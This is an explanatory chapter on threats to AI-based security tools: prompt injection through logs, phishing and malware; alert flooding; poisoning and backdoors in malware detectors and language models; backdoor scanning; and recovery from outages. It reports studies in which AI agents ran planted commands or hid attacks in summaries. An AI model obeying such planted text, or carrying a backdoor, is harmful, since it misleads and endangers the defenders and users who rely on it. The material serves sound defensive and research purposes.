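A language-model analyst is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its data as an instruction. Evidence and instructions both reach the model as text, and attackers write some of the evidence. For example, a server's log records the addresses that visitors request and the usernames they try, so an attacker can put a message to the model in either.

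Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested planted text in 48 conditions, combining four kinds of text, four levels of defence and three tasks. Each condition had 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious and carrying planted text. The table shows how often the planted text hid or played down the attack.

| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommended responses | Average |
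| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields, suspicious phrases removed | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields, fixed set of answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

These averages understate the danger, because they include kinds of text that almost never worked, and an attacker would choose the most effective kind. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions changed no labels. False claims of authority changed 68% of malicious labels to benign without a defence and 33% with a fixed set of answers. For summaries, text that imitated the log's formatting succeeded 96% of the time without a defence and 38% with fixed answers.

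Summaries are easier to manipulate because a model can leave out an attack or describe it mildly without calling it harmless. A monitor that looked only for explicit "benign" verdicts would have missed nearly all the misleading summaries.

The experiment used only GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which could not run commands. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models, some much newer, as agents that read cloud logs and could try to fix problems. The test software intercepted their commands. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%, and its Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0%. When Shah told the agents to investigate but not to carry out fixes, the rate was below 2% for every model except Llama, which still issued the command in 30% of trials.

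Recognising an attack was not enough to prevent harm. Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 72% of trials, yet it issued some other dangerous command in 19%, compared with none when the logs contained no attack. Shah also got results for two commercial prompt-injection filters and one open-source one. Each caught at most one of 32 planted texts, although they flagged the same texts outside a log.

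All eight models are weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates are dated. Limiting an agent's powers helps whatever the rates are, because an agent that can only read logs cannot run a planted command even if it is misled. Shah recommends giving agents the fewest permissions they need and requiring a person to approve any change. *AI security tools can be manipulated into running malware, researchers warn* (Sandle, 2026) describes research in which text also manipulated dedicated security tools into running malware.

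Criminals and state-linked groups have begun to try this. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described an early malware sample containing a message to AI tools, which failed against the models tested. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports phishing emails with hidden instructions aimed at the recipient's AI assistant. Fetterman's *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026) examined 84 malware samples collected up to July 2026 and found that the best techniques helped the attacker in about 35% of test runs. The text has to be readable to affect the model, so a simple search can also find it. Ordinary programs rarely need to include a message telling an AI analyst that they are safe, so such a message is good evidence that the file is malicious.

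### Attacks on attention

Some attackers try to stop an AI detector from reaching any verdict. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes malware, linked to North Korea, that contains 38 fake system messages designed to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* reports that a Russia-aligned group put a request for dangerous information in a script's comments, apparently hoping that an AI scanner would refuse to read further. The same article mentions a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to fill a model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. A security system should therefore record a refusal or a partial reading as "not checked" and send the file to another tool.

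Attackers can also overload the analysts. The SOC described earlier gets 1,000 alerts a day, and its analysts can read 200. If its triage agent escalates 18.4% of alerts, as the most careful design tested by Tsegai and colleagues did, the analysts get 184 cases. An attacker who sets off another 1,000 alerts would double that to 368, and 168 cases would go unread. The important alert could be among them even if the detector and the agent are both working as designed.

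Attackers can also do harm by flooding a mail filter, which leaves analysts with more held messages than they can promptly review. If someone sends the invented company 10,000 crude attacks in one day, the learned filter holds about 9,800 of them. This keeps them out of inboxes, but the queue grows to nearly 12,000 messages, including 198 legitimate ones. The analysts can review 3,000 that day and have time for 842 extra reviews a day afterwards, so they would need more than ten days to clear the backlog.

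Grouping near-identical items helps in both cases, since analysts can judge thousands of copies by checking a few. But an attacker may make the real attack resemble the flood, so analysts should also sample each group at random and separately review any alert about an important machine.

### Making a filter block the wrong people

An attacker can try to disrupt a business by getting its defences to block legitimate customers or suppliers. Many mobile users may share one network address, so if a website automatically blocks any address that sends hostile requests, one person can get everyone at that address locked out. A criminal who closely copies a supplier's invoices may cause a mail filter to start holding the real ones, especially if the copies enter the filter's training data, which is a form of data poisoning.

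The usual ways to catch more attacks, such as lowering the detection threshold or blocking automatically sooner, also make it easier for attackers to trigger wrongful blocks. Blocking an account or a session is safer than blocking a shared address, and automatic blocks are safer if they expire. A company can also cap how many established customers the software may block in an hour without a person's approval. The cap will sometimes delay a justified block, so it should be stricter for actions that lock people out than for those that only hold mail for review.

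### Responding to an active bypass

Suppose a company discovers that a new trick has been getting 50 phishing messages a day past its filter for ten days. Before deleting the messages from users' inboxes, the team should save the originals, their scores and the version of the filter that produced those scores. Deleting the messages first would protect users a little sooner, but engineers could no longer reproduce the failure or check that a fix works.

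Next, the team can reduce what the attacker learns. For example, a mail system can accept a suspicious message and quietly quarantine it, because rejecting it immediately would confirm that the attempt failed. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as having four layers, and a blocked spammer usually cannot tell which one was responsible. The same attempt may also get different responses at different times. But honest senders whose mail disappears cannot correct the mistake, so the company needs to give them another way to ask about it. Secrecy also does little to protect a product that attackers can buy and test at home.

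The team should then search past mail for the same trick, since attackers reuse what works. Fetterman found one message to AI tools copied word for word into nine other scripts by at least four separate actors. The search finds users who received the phishing messages and tests a possible rule. If the pattern matches 560 messages from the past 30 days and 500 of them are attacks, a rule based on it would hold about two good messages a day.

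That is a small drawback compared with stopping 50 attacks, so the company can add the rule immediately, with an owner and an expiry date. The rule should match the trick rather than one exact message, because an attacker can evade an exact match by changing a word.

Retraining comes last because it takes longest. The REPLICANT results suggest that adding recent mail will not be enough, and that the training data should include the preserved messages and varied imitations of them. The team can hold back some of the imitations for testing, and remove the temporary rule once the new filter catches those imitations without it.

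### Whether a temporary rule only moves the attacker

Adi Ashkenazy, one of the researchers who bypassed Cylance, told SearchSecurity that a quick blacklist "would be defeated easily" and that a real repair meant changing the model's features and retraining it. He was probably right about a determined attacker, but a blacklist can be worth having even if it works for only a few days.

Suppose each trick works for $r$ days before the company blocks it, and the attacker then needs $s$ days to find another. Tricks get through for a fraction $r/(r+s)$ of the time. If the company responds in one day and the attacker needs three, that fraction is 25%, and on average about 12 of the 50 daily attacks get through. If the company takes nine days, the fraction rises to 75%. If the attacker uses a program that finds a new trick in a tenth of a day, tricks get through 91% of the time even with a one-day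 response, and the objection largely holds. It also holds if the attacker keeps spare tricks ready.

Observed behaviour suggests that many attackers are slower than that. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious trait in common. Apruzzese (2022) notes that phishers carry on even though a phishing site becomes useless once it is on a blocklist. Blocklists force them to keep paying for new sites.

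The rule becomes harmful if the company treats it as the repair. Analysts see fewer misses, so retraining seems less urgent, and the weakness remains for the next person who finds it. Setting the rule to expire on the retrained filter's planned release date makes any delay in retraining visible, because someone has to justify each extension.

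## Poisoned or tampered components

Blocking a trick and retraining on it works only if the filter and its training data are sound. A component is compromised when an attacker controls part of the component itself, not just the inputs it judges. The attacker may have poisoned its training data, or edited or replaced the model file. A corrupted update channel, which delivers new models and rules, can send a bad file to every customer at once. An attacker can also steal a security agent's credentials and use its powers, for example to close alerts, even if the model is untouched.

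Some poisoning shifts a detector's verdicts in general, but a backdoor affects only inputs that contain a pattern the attacker chose. The model gives the verdict the attacker wants on those inputs and behaves normally on the rest.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

Suppose the invented company's filter has a backdoor that passes any message containing a certain phrase. The 200 planted attacks don't contain the phrase, so the filter still catches about 98% of them. If the attacker sends five such messages a day, an audit of 1,500 random passed messages has a 4% chance of including one. Rescoring a suspicious message with a trusted copy of the same version reveals a swapped file but not poisoning, because both copies were trained on the same data.

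A compromised component's own reports are also unreliable. An attacker who controls an agent could have it close an alert about its own account and write a plausible explanation. Investigators therefore need records from other systems, such as the mail server and the login service, stored where the component cannot change them.

### Poisoned malware detectors in the laboratory

Security vendors retrain their detectors on files from outside, some of which attackers write. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) called this pipeline a "natural injection point". Shapira, Rosenberg and Shabtai poisoned a classifier trained on the EMBER data in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020). Its detection rate for malware carrying the pattern they had planted fell from 99.23% to as low as 0%, depending on the amount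 of poison.

Some poisoning attacks on malware detectors work even when the training files are correctly labeled. The attacker adds a pattern to harmless files, and the detector learns to treat the pattern as a sign of harmlessness. The attacker therefore doesn't need to control the labels, which *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, considered "almost impossible" because vendors usually combine the verdicts of several antivirus engines. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) warns that outside threat feeds give attackers a way to supply these files, and that the attack is hard to notice because the detector still performs normally on clean files.

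More recent work shows that attackers can influence the labels too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, made small changes to files that reversed the verdicts of 13 antivirus engines but left the files almost the same to a learned detector. They added the mislabelled files to the training data of eight detectors to make the detectors misjudge 60 chosen files, half malicious and half harmless. On average, the detectors misjudged 56% of these targets with five poisoned copies per target and 92% with 100 copies. The average F1 score on clean files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. The attack still succeeded 82% of the time against the best of six defences.

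The experiment assumed that the victim would collect all the poisoned files, which made up only 0.06% of the training data per target but 3.7% for all 60 targets together. The researchers also submitted 60 altered files to VirusTotal, a service that combines more than 70 engines. Detections of the harmless files rose from none to 26 on average, well above the ten or so at which a file is often labelled malicious. Detections of the malware fell from 52 to 29, so it would probably still have been labelled malicious. For now, the attack looks more practical for getting legitimate software blocked than for getting malware through. The engines also recognised the original malware, so a company that runs ordinary antivirus alongside its learned detector would probably still catch it.

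### How much poison is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers do not need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, so large datasets are not necessarily hard to poison. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and tried to make them write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In a related experiment, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly.

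Gibberish is simple to teach. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent run an attacker's command when a request contained a certain pattern. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, more than 200 times as much text as in the 250-document attack, then trained their largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, for its job on clean data. When the pattern was present, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of test requests. It almost never did so without the pattern, and it scored as well as a clean agent on capability tests. A rarer kind of pattern worked for only 10.5% of requests, so success depends heavily on the attack's design.

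A security company that builds an AI analyst on someone else's language model could inherit such a backdoor, and further training on clean data might not remove it.

### Attempts on a deployed filter

All of these results come from laboratories. Public accounts of attacks on working detectors are much rarer. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) gives one of the clearest, from Google's experience with Gmail. Some of the most advanced spam groups reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn from the reports. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how far any of them shifted the filter, so this is good evidence that attackers try to poison detectors, but not that they succeed. The lack of public successes is weak reassurance, because victims may not notice a backdoor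 that works.

An earlier laboratory study suggests why spammers might expect this to work. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. Attackers already send 1% of the invented company's mail, though the company may not train on all of it.

Bursztein recommends capping how many training examples each user contributes, running a new model beside the old one on the same traffic, and requiring every new model to pass a curated test set. With a cap of five examples per user, an attacker who needed 250 would have to control 50 accounts. The other two precautions should catch a broad shift like the one the spammers wanted, but a backdoor would probably get past both, because neither the traffic nor the test set is likely to contain the pattern that triggers it.

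Attackers can also poison a model through sources other than user reports. According to Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, one of the company's mail models takes its training labels from Kaspersky's Anti-Spam engine. Anyone who can consistently fool the engine could therefore influence the model.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

A company can also examine the model itself. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, spent several years on this problem, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It was arguably more successful but needs much more computing.

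Backdoor detection results varied a great deal. One weight-analysis method was tested on six sets of models and scored by how often it ranked a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one. It scored 89% to 100% on five sets and 52%, about the same as guessing, on the sixth. For Android malware classifiers, an existing method scored 87% overall but 62% against one type of attack. The four best detectors for language models were perfect on backdoors that nearly always worked, but the worst of the four did little better than chance on 12 models with less reliable backdoors.

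Reese and colleagues also found "natural" backdoors, which models pick up by learning false shortcuts from ordinary data. Cylance's bias towards a video game had a similar effect. A scan that finds such a weakness is useful but doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical backdoor scanner for models that anyone can download. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18. The scanner relies partly on models repeating fragments of the poisoned text they were trained on. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched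 Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a different backdoor and found one related output among 512.

False alarms can also come from harmless differences in training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a test that flagged every backdoored model in the study. It also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate, until the researchers corrected for that difference. Operators have good reason to take a suspect model out of service after a positive scan, but they need more evidence than a negative scan to restore it.

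### Isolate the component and preserve the evidence

When a team suspects that a component has been compromised, it should switch to a fallback and remove the component's ability to act. For an agent, that means revoking its keys and access tokens and ending its open sessions, since a new password alone may leave the attacker logged in. The team should also pause automatic updates and retraining. Otherwise the next run may train on more poisoned data and replace the oldest backup.

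The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, an industry coalition, advises making forensic copies before containing the incident. That is sensible for a mail filter, where copying takes minutes. But if an agent can still close alerts or change settings, cutting its privileges first is safer. This destroys little evidence as long as nobody resets the agent's memory or reloads its model.

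The team needs copies of the weights, the training data and labels, the configuration, any stored instructions and the logs. The logs should include the component's exact outputs. As CoSAI points out, an AI model may respond differently to the same input the next time, so investigators can't rely on reproducing what it did.

### Dating the compromise

A backup is useful only if it predates the compromise, so the team has to work out when the compromise began. The evidence for this depends on what the attacker changed. In the table below, a hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents.

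| What the attacker changed | Evidence of the date |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | The first stored version that misjudges a preserved attack, and the first contribution from the suspect source |
| Model file | The first day on which the file's hash differs from the release record |
| Update channel | The first delivery that differs from a copy obtained from the publisher by another route |
| Agent's credentials | The first login or action that the agent's owners cannot explain |

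To find when poisoned data took effect, engineers can run the preserved attack through each stored version of the model. If versions 1 to 9 catch it and later versions let it through, the backdoor became effective in version 10, but the poisoning may have begun much earlier. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents had no visible effect, while 250 were enough to create a backdoor. If an attacker added 25 a week and the same threshold applied to the company's filter, the model would appear sound for nine weeks while poisoned documents accumulated in its data.

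Version 9 would then be safe to run, but it would not be safe to build on because its training data would already contain 225 poisoned examples, and another 25 would recreate the backdoor. The team therefore needs a rollback date for the model and an earlier one for the data. If the team has no example of the attack to replay, it has to rely on access logs and the history of each data source, and should choose the earliest plausible date.

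### When every backup is poisoned

Suppose the company retrains its filter every week, stores the last eight versions, and finds out today that someone poisoned the data 90 days ago. The oldest stored version is at most 56 days old, so all eight were trained on poisoned data and the company no longer has a clean version to restore.

If discovery takes $D$ days and the company retrains every $T$ days, it needs to keep

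$$n = \left\lceil \frac{D}{T} \right\rceil + 1$$

versions to be sure of having one from before the poisoning. For 90 days and weekly retraining, that is 14. Retraining more often makes the problem worse if the number of backups stays the same. With daily retraining, eight versions cover about a week.

Storing every version for years is unnecessary, because older backups can be further apart:

| Stored versions | Age that the oldest always reaches | Clean version after 90 days? |
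| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 weekly | 49 days | No |
| 14 weekly | 91 days | Yes |
| 8 weekly and 12 monthly | About 11 months | Yes, though up to a month older than necessary |

An old snapshot has usually drifted, but if the filter loses two points of recall a month, the snapshot would still beat the old rules until it was about nine months old. Snapshots have to be stored where the training system can't overwrite them, or an attacker who controls that system can replace them too.

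The company also needs snapshots of its training data, which are harder to keep because they take more space and old mail contains personal information that the company may have to delete. If it can't keep the messages, it can at least keep a record of their sources, dates and hashes.

### Rebuild the model

Restoring a snapshot gives engineers time to train a clean replacement. They should start from new weights or a version that predates the poisoning, since retraining the compromised model on clean data may not remove a backdoor. They should also discard any labels that came from that model's verdicts.

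How much data they lose depends on their records. If they know only that poisoning began 90 days ago, they have to drop all the data collected since then. At the same rate of drift, the rebuilt filter would start at 92% recall and miss 160 attacks a day. If they can trace every example to its source, they can remove the suspect feed and keep the rest of the recent data, which could bring missed attacks back down to close to 40 a day.

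Before release, the team should test the new model on the preserved attacks and variations of them. It also needs to close the route the attacker used, or the next retraining may bring the poison back.

### Re-examine past decisions

Over 90 days, the compromised filter passed about 17.8 million messages. If the team knows the attacker's pattern, it should first search these messages for it. The rebuilt filter can then rescore whatever mail the company still has. At its normal false-positive rate, it would flag up to about 17,800 good messages, and reviewing them would take three weeks of the analysts' spare capacity. The analysts should start with mail to people who can make payments or change systems.

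Other decisions may need correcting. A compromised agent may have closed alerts, created exemptions or caused other tools to learn from false data. A detector poisoned to block legitimate software may have blocklisted a supplier. If the attacker stole credentials, the team has to review everything the account did, including actions that looked like routine maintenance. Retraining the model would not help in that case.

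### What signing, provenance and unlearning leave uncovered

To sign a model, its publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. Before loading the file, the customer's software checks the signature with the matching public key. This catches files swapped or edited after release but not poisoning, because the publisher signs whatever model the training produced. A thief with the private key can sign anything. An attacker who controls the update channel can deliver an old but correctly signed version with known weaknesses, so the customer's software also needs to check the version number, with an authorised exception for deliberate rollbacks.

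Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from, who labelled it and when it arrived. It makes selective removal possible, as in the rebuild above. But a known source can still be dishonest or inaccurate. In the *Weaponizing Ground Truth* experiment, the wrong labels came from real antivirus engines working as usual, so a provenance record would have shown nothing odd about their source.

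Unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training examples without retraining the whole model. One way is to split the data into ten parts, train a separate small model on each, and combine their outputs. If the poison is in one part, engineers retrain only the model trained on that part. This works well if they group data by source, but an attacker who uses many accounts may reach all ten parts. Other methods adjust the weights of a finished model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one that improved backdoor removal without requiring defenders to know the backdoors' patterns. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, since defenders can't be sure that nothing remains.

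This hardly matters for a small mail filter, which is easy to retrain in full, but it matters much more for a large language model that the company bought and can't retrain. If that model has a backdoor, the company can ask the supplier for a rebuilt version or switch to a model with a different origin. Until then, it can limit the damage by letting the model take only actions that a person has approved.

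## Loss of service and shared dependencies

A company that suspects a backdoor in its language model may take the model out of service. More often, a component stops responding without an attack. Failures with different causes can look alike from outside, but retrying the request fixes some and makes others worse.

| Cause | What the security system sees | Does trying again help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
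| Crash | No connection, or an error | Often, after a restart |
| Provider outage | Errors on some or all requests | Sometimes, if only some requests fail |
| Rate limit (a provider's cap on a customer's requests) | Refusals above the cap | Only after a pause |
| Slow answers | Verdicts that arrive too late to use | Rarely, and it adds load |
| Lost network | No connection, though the service is healthy | Once the connection returns |
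| Retired model | An error for a model that no longer exists | No |
| Withdrawn access | A refusal | No, until someone restores access |

Slow answers are easy to overlook because the service is still running. Microsoft Defender holds an unknown file for ten seconds by default while it waits for a cloud verdict, so a verdict that takes eleven seconds arrives after the file has started to run. Loss of service from a retired model is the easiest to avoid, since providers usually announce the retirement date and customers only have to switch models before then.

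An AI analyst can also lose access to the records it needs while its model works normally. For almost 25 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026, a Microsoft 365 fault caused the tools Claude uses to search mail and calendars to return errors for many requests (Anthropic incident log, 2026). The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested tended to close a case after an empty search. Software therefore has to report a failed search as an error, so that the agent can't mistake it for a search that found nothing.

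On 13 November, another incident at Anthropic delayed scans by its Claude Security service. Scheduled tasks ran late, some by two hours or more, and others never ran. A customer may get no error message when a scan doesn't start, so the customer's own software should raise an alarm if no result arrives by a set time.

Outages of AI services seem to be getting more common. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026) reports the number of days on which user complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's daily median. Across four major AI apps, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Growth in the number of users may explain part of the rise, particularly if the median covers the whole period.

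### Why two services are less safe than they look

A service with 99.5% uptime, a realistic figure, is down for 43.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. On 26 August 2026, Anthropic's status page (2026) showed 99.46% uptime for the Claude API over the previous 90 days, or nearly 12 hours of downtime. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* puts ChatGPT's downtime at about eight hours over 90 days, based on OpenAI's figure of 99.64% uptime.

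Suppose a SOC's triage agent can switch between two services that are each up 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down for $0.005^2$ of the year, or about 13 minutes. But the two may use the same cloud, network supplier or login service, so they could have a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts together.

Nuclear engineers developed a simple way to account for this in the 1970s, called the beta-factor model. It divides each part's downtime $q$ (as a fraction of the year) into a share $\beta$ from events that disable both parts and a share $1-\beta$ from events that affect only one. Both parts are then down for a fraction

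$$Q = \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2.$$

With $q = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first term is 4.38 hours a year and the second is about 11 minutes. The 10% of failures that are shared account for nearly all the time without service.

| Shared part of downtime ($\beta$) | Two services both down, per year | Three services all down, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 13 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 1% | 39 minutes | 26 minutes |
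| 5% | 2 hours 23 minutes | 2 hours 11 minutes |
| 10% | 4 hours 33 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |
| 20% | 8 hours 54 minutes | 8 hours 46 minutes |

If 10% of each service's downtime is shared, paying for a third service prevents ten minutes of downtime a year, while halving the shared downtime prevents more than two hours. A company should therefore find out what its first two services have in common before it buys a third.

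$\beta$ is hard to estimate because shared failures are rare, and a company with five years of records may have recorded one or none. The model also assumes that a shared event disables every service completely, and it omits failures of the switch between services. Its result is an average, so four and a half hours a year could mean one outage of nearly two days every ten years, which needs a different plan from a short outage every few months.

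### Three AI services on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within a few hours of each other. The times below come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*.

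| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Provider's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | None in its status updates |

All three had open incidents for about an hour and a half. OpenAI applied a mitigation after 34 minutes, so the worst of the overlap may have been shorter. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google listed no incident.

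The Claude and Grok outages may well have shared a cause. SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of SpaceX's partners and agreed in May to use more than 300 megawatts of capacity at a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026).

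The timing fits as well. If two services each had 15 outages a year at random times, an outage of one would start within seven minutes of an outage of the other about once every 170 years. Outages cluster in busy hours, and people look for coincidences after the fact, so the real odds are less extreme.

However, nobody has confirmed the link. WIRED reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited an external source. ChatGPT's outage began more than an hour after the other two and may have been a coincidence. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare showed no broad failure that would explain all the outages. Info-Tech Research Group concluded that the evidence supported overlapping outages rather than one common outage.

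A SOC that used Claude and kept Grok as its backup would have had neither that morning. How it should revise its plan depends on the cause. If the Memphis data centre caused both outages, the two services have a high $\beta$ and the SOC should choose a different pair. If the outages coincided by chance, the same pair could still be a reasonable choice. Until Anthropic publishes a cause, the cautious assumption is that the outages had a common cause.

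Services can also share suppliers in less visible ways. On the day of the Cloudflare outage in November 2025, Anthropic attributed about three hours of errors on claude.ai to a third-party vendor, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025).

### Every Claude model at once

The outage of 23 November 2026 was simpler. At 09:49 UTC, Anthropic announced it was investigating errors on requests to Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists the API, claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork as affected.

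IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) reproduces the later updates. Anthropic had identified the cause by 09:58 and deployed a fix by 10:08, but didn't say what the cause was. The tracker showed the service as normal again at 11:08, 78 minutes after it first detected problems.

A common fallback is to send a request to a smaller model from the same provider when the main one fails. This works if only one model is overloaded, but it would have helped little on 23 November, because the small and large models were failing together.

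The outage was short enough for many security teams to wait out. A SOC with 1,000 alerts a day would have received about 54 in 78 minutes, if they arrived evenly. Analysts could have read the few most important ones and left the rest for the agent. Waiting is harder with a live mail filter, since about 10,800 messages would reach the invented company in the same time.

### When a provider or government withdraws access

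A withdrawal of access can last much longer, and the customer's engineers can do nothing to shorten it. The clearest case so far began at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

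The government cited national security. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and disputed that this justified a recall. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

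During the roughly 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, a SOC that depended on it and had no substitute would have received about 19,000 alerts, of which its analysts could have read 3,800. If it had already tested another model, it would hardly have noticed the loss. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so even an older Claude model could have served as a temporary replacement. A backup from the same provider was therefore a good choice in June, although it would have been a poor one on 23 November.

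Customers can also lose access because of who they are. In February 2026, after a dispute about the military's use of AI, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that the Pentagon got six months to phase it out because military platforms already contained it.

Choosing a second American provider would not fully remove this risk. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. One government can restrict several providers at once, so its decisions are a possible common cause of lost service even if the providers' data centres have nothing in common.

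A vendor's own suppliers can also withdraw service. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the computing capacity it leases out if a customer's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. A bank that buys a security product built on Claude would depend on a contract between two companies it may never have dealt with.

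Most organisations haven't mapped such dependencies, according to IANS Research's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026). In it, the security adviser George Gerchow warns that five or six of a company's software vendors might use the same underlying model. A company can ask each vendor which model its product uses, who hosts it and where, and what the product does when the model is unavailable. If the mail filter, the triage agent and the tool for reporting phishing all depend on one model, the company should plan for losing all three at once.

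### The SentinelOne outage of May 2025

An endpoint detector that runs on the machine it protects depends much less on a remote service. SentinelOne sells such software, along with a cloud console that security teams use to manage it. On 29 May 2025, customers lost access to the console for more than six hours.

SentinelOne (2025) traced the outage to an old control system that it was about to retire. Creating a new account triggered the system, and a software flaw made it misread the current network settings as errors. At 13:37 UTC, it replaced a table of routes, which direct traffic between parts of the network, with an empty backup. Engineers found the missing routes at 14:27 but had to restore some of them by hand, which took until 20:05. The backlog of data took until 10:00 the next morning to clear.

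SentinelOne said customers' machines remained protected throughout because the software on them can detect and block attacks without a constant cloud connection. This is the company's account of its own product, though the design makes it plausible. But security teams couldn't log in, view their data or manage their machines. SentinelOne's managed response staff, who watch for attacks on customers' behalf, also lost their view of those machines. If the local software had rated an attack only as suspicious and left it for a person to judge, nobody could have seen it in the console.

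During the outage, one level of service, automatic blocking, continued while another, human investigation, stopped. A customer could prepare for losing human investigation by keeping a separate copy of important logs and another way to disconnect a machine from the network.

SentinelOne also lacked a public status page independent of the systems that had failed. It posted its first notice in the customer portal 73 minutes after the routes disappeared, and sent its first email to all customers nearly five hours after they disappeared. Customers who relied on the company for news would not have known for part of the afternoon whether they were under attack.

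A second outage, on 20 October 2025, began at AWS and disrupted SentinelOne's services for 27 hours. Pingoru's *[NA1] Service Interruption due to AWS Outage* (2025) reproduces a notice in which SentinelOne again said that endpoints were still protected. The longer such an outage lasts, the more the customer depends on the detection data already on the endpoints.

### Mostly ordinary causes

None of the published causes of these outages involved a model that had learned something wrong. Daniel Papasian and Todd Underwood, two Google engineers, found a similar pattern in a decade of outages in one of Google's largest machine-learning pipelines. In *How ML Breaks* (2020), they attributed 60 of 96 outages (62.5%) to problems that were not specific to machine learning. Many of these problems arose because the pipeline ran across a large number of machines that had to coordinate their work.

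In a conference talk that cites the study, McGlohon (2021) lists the usual causes of failure as badly validated releases, overload and unexpected interactions between systems. Web engineers have had decades to develop remedies for all three.

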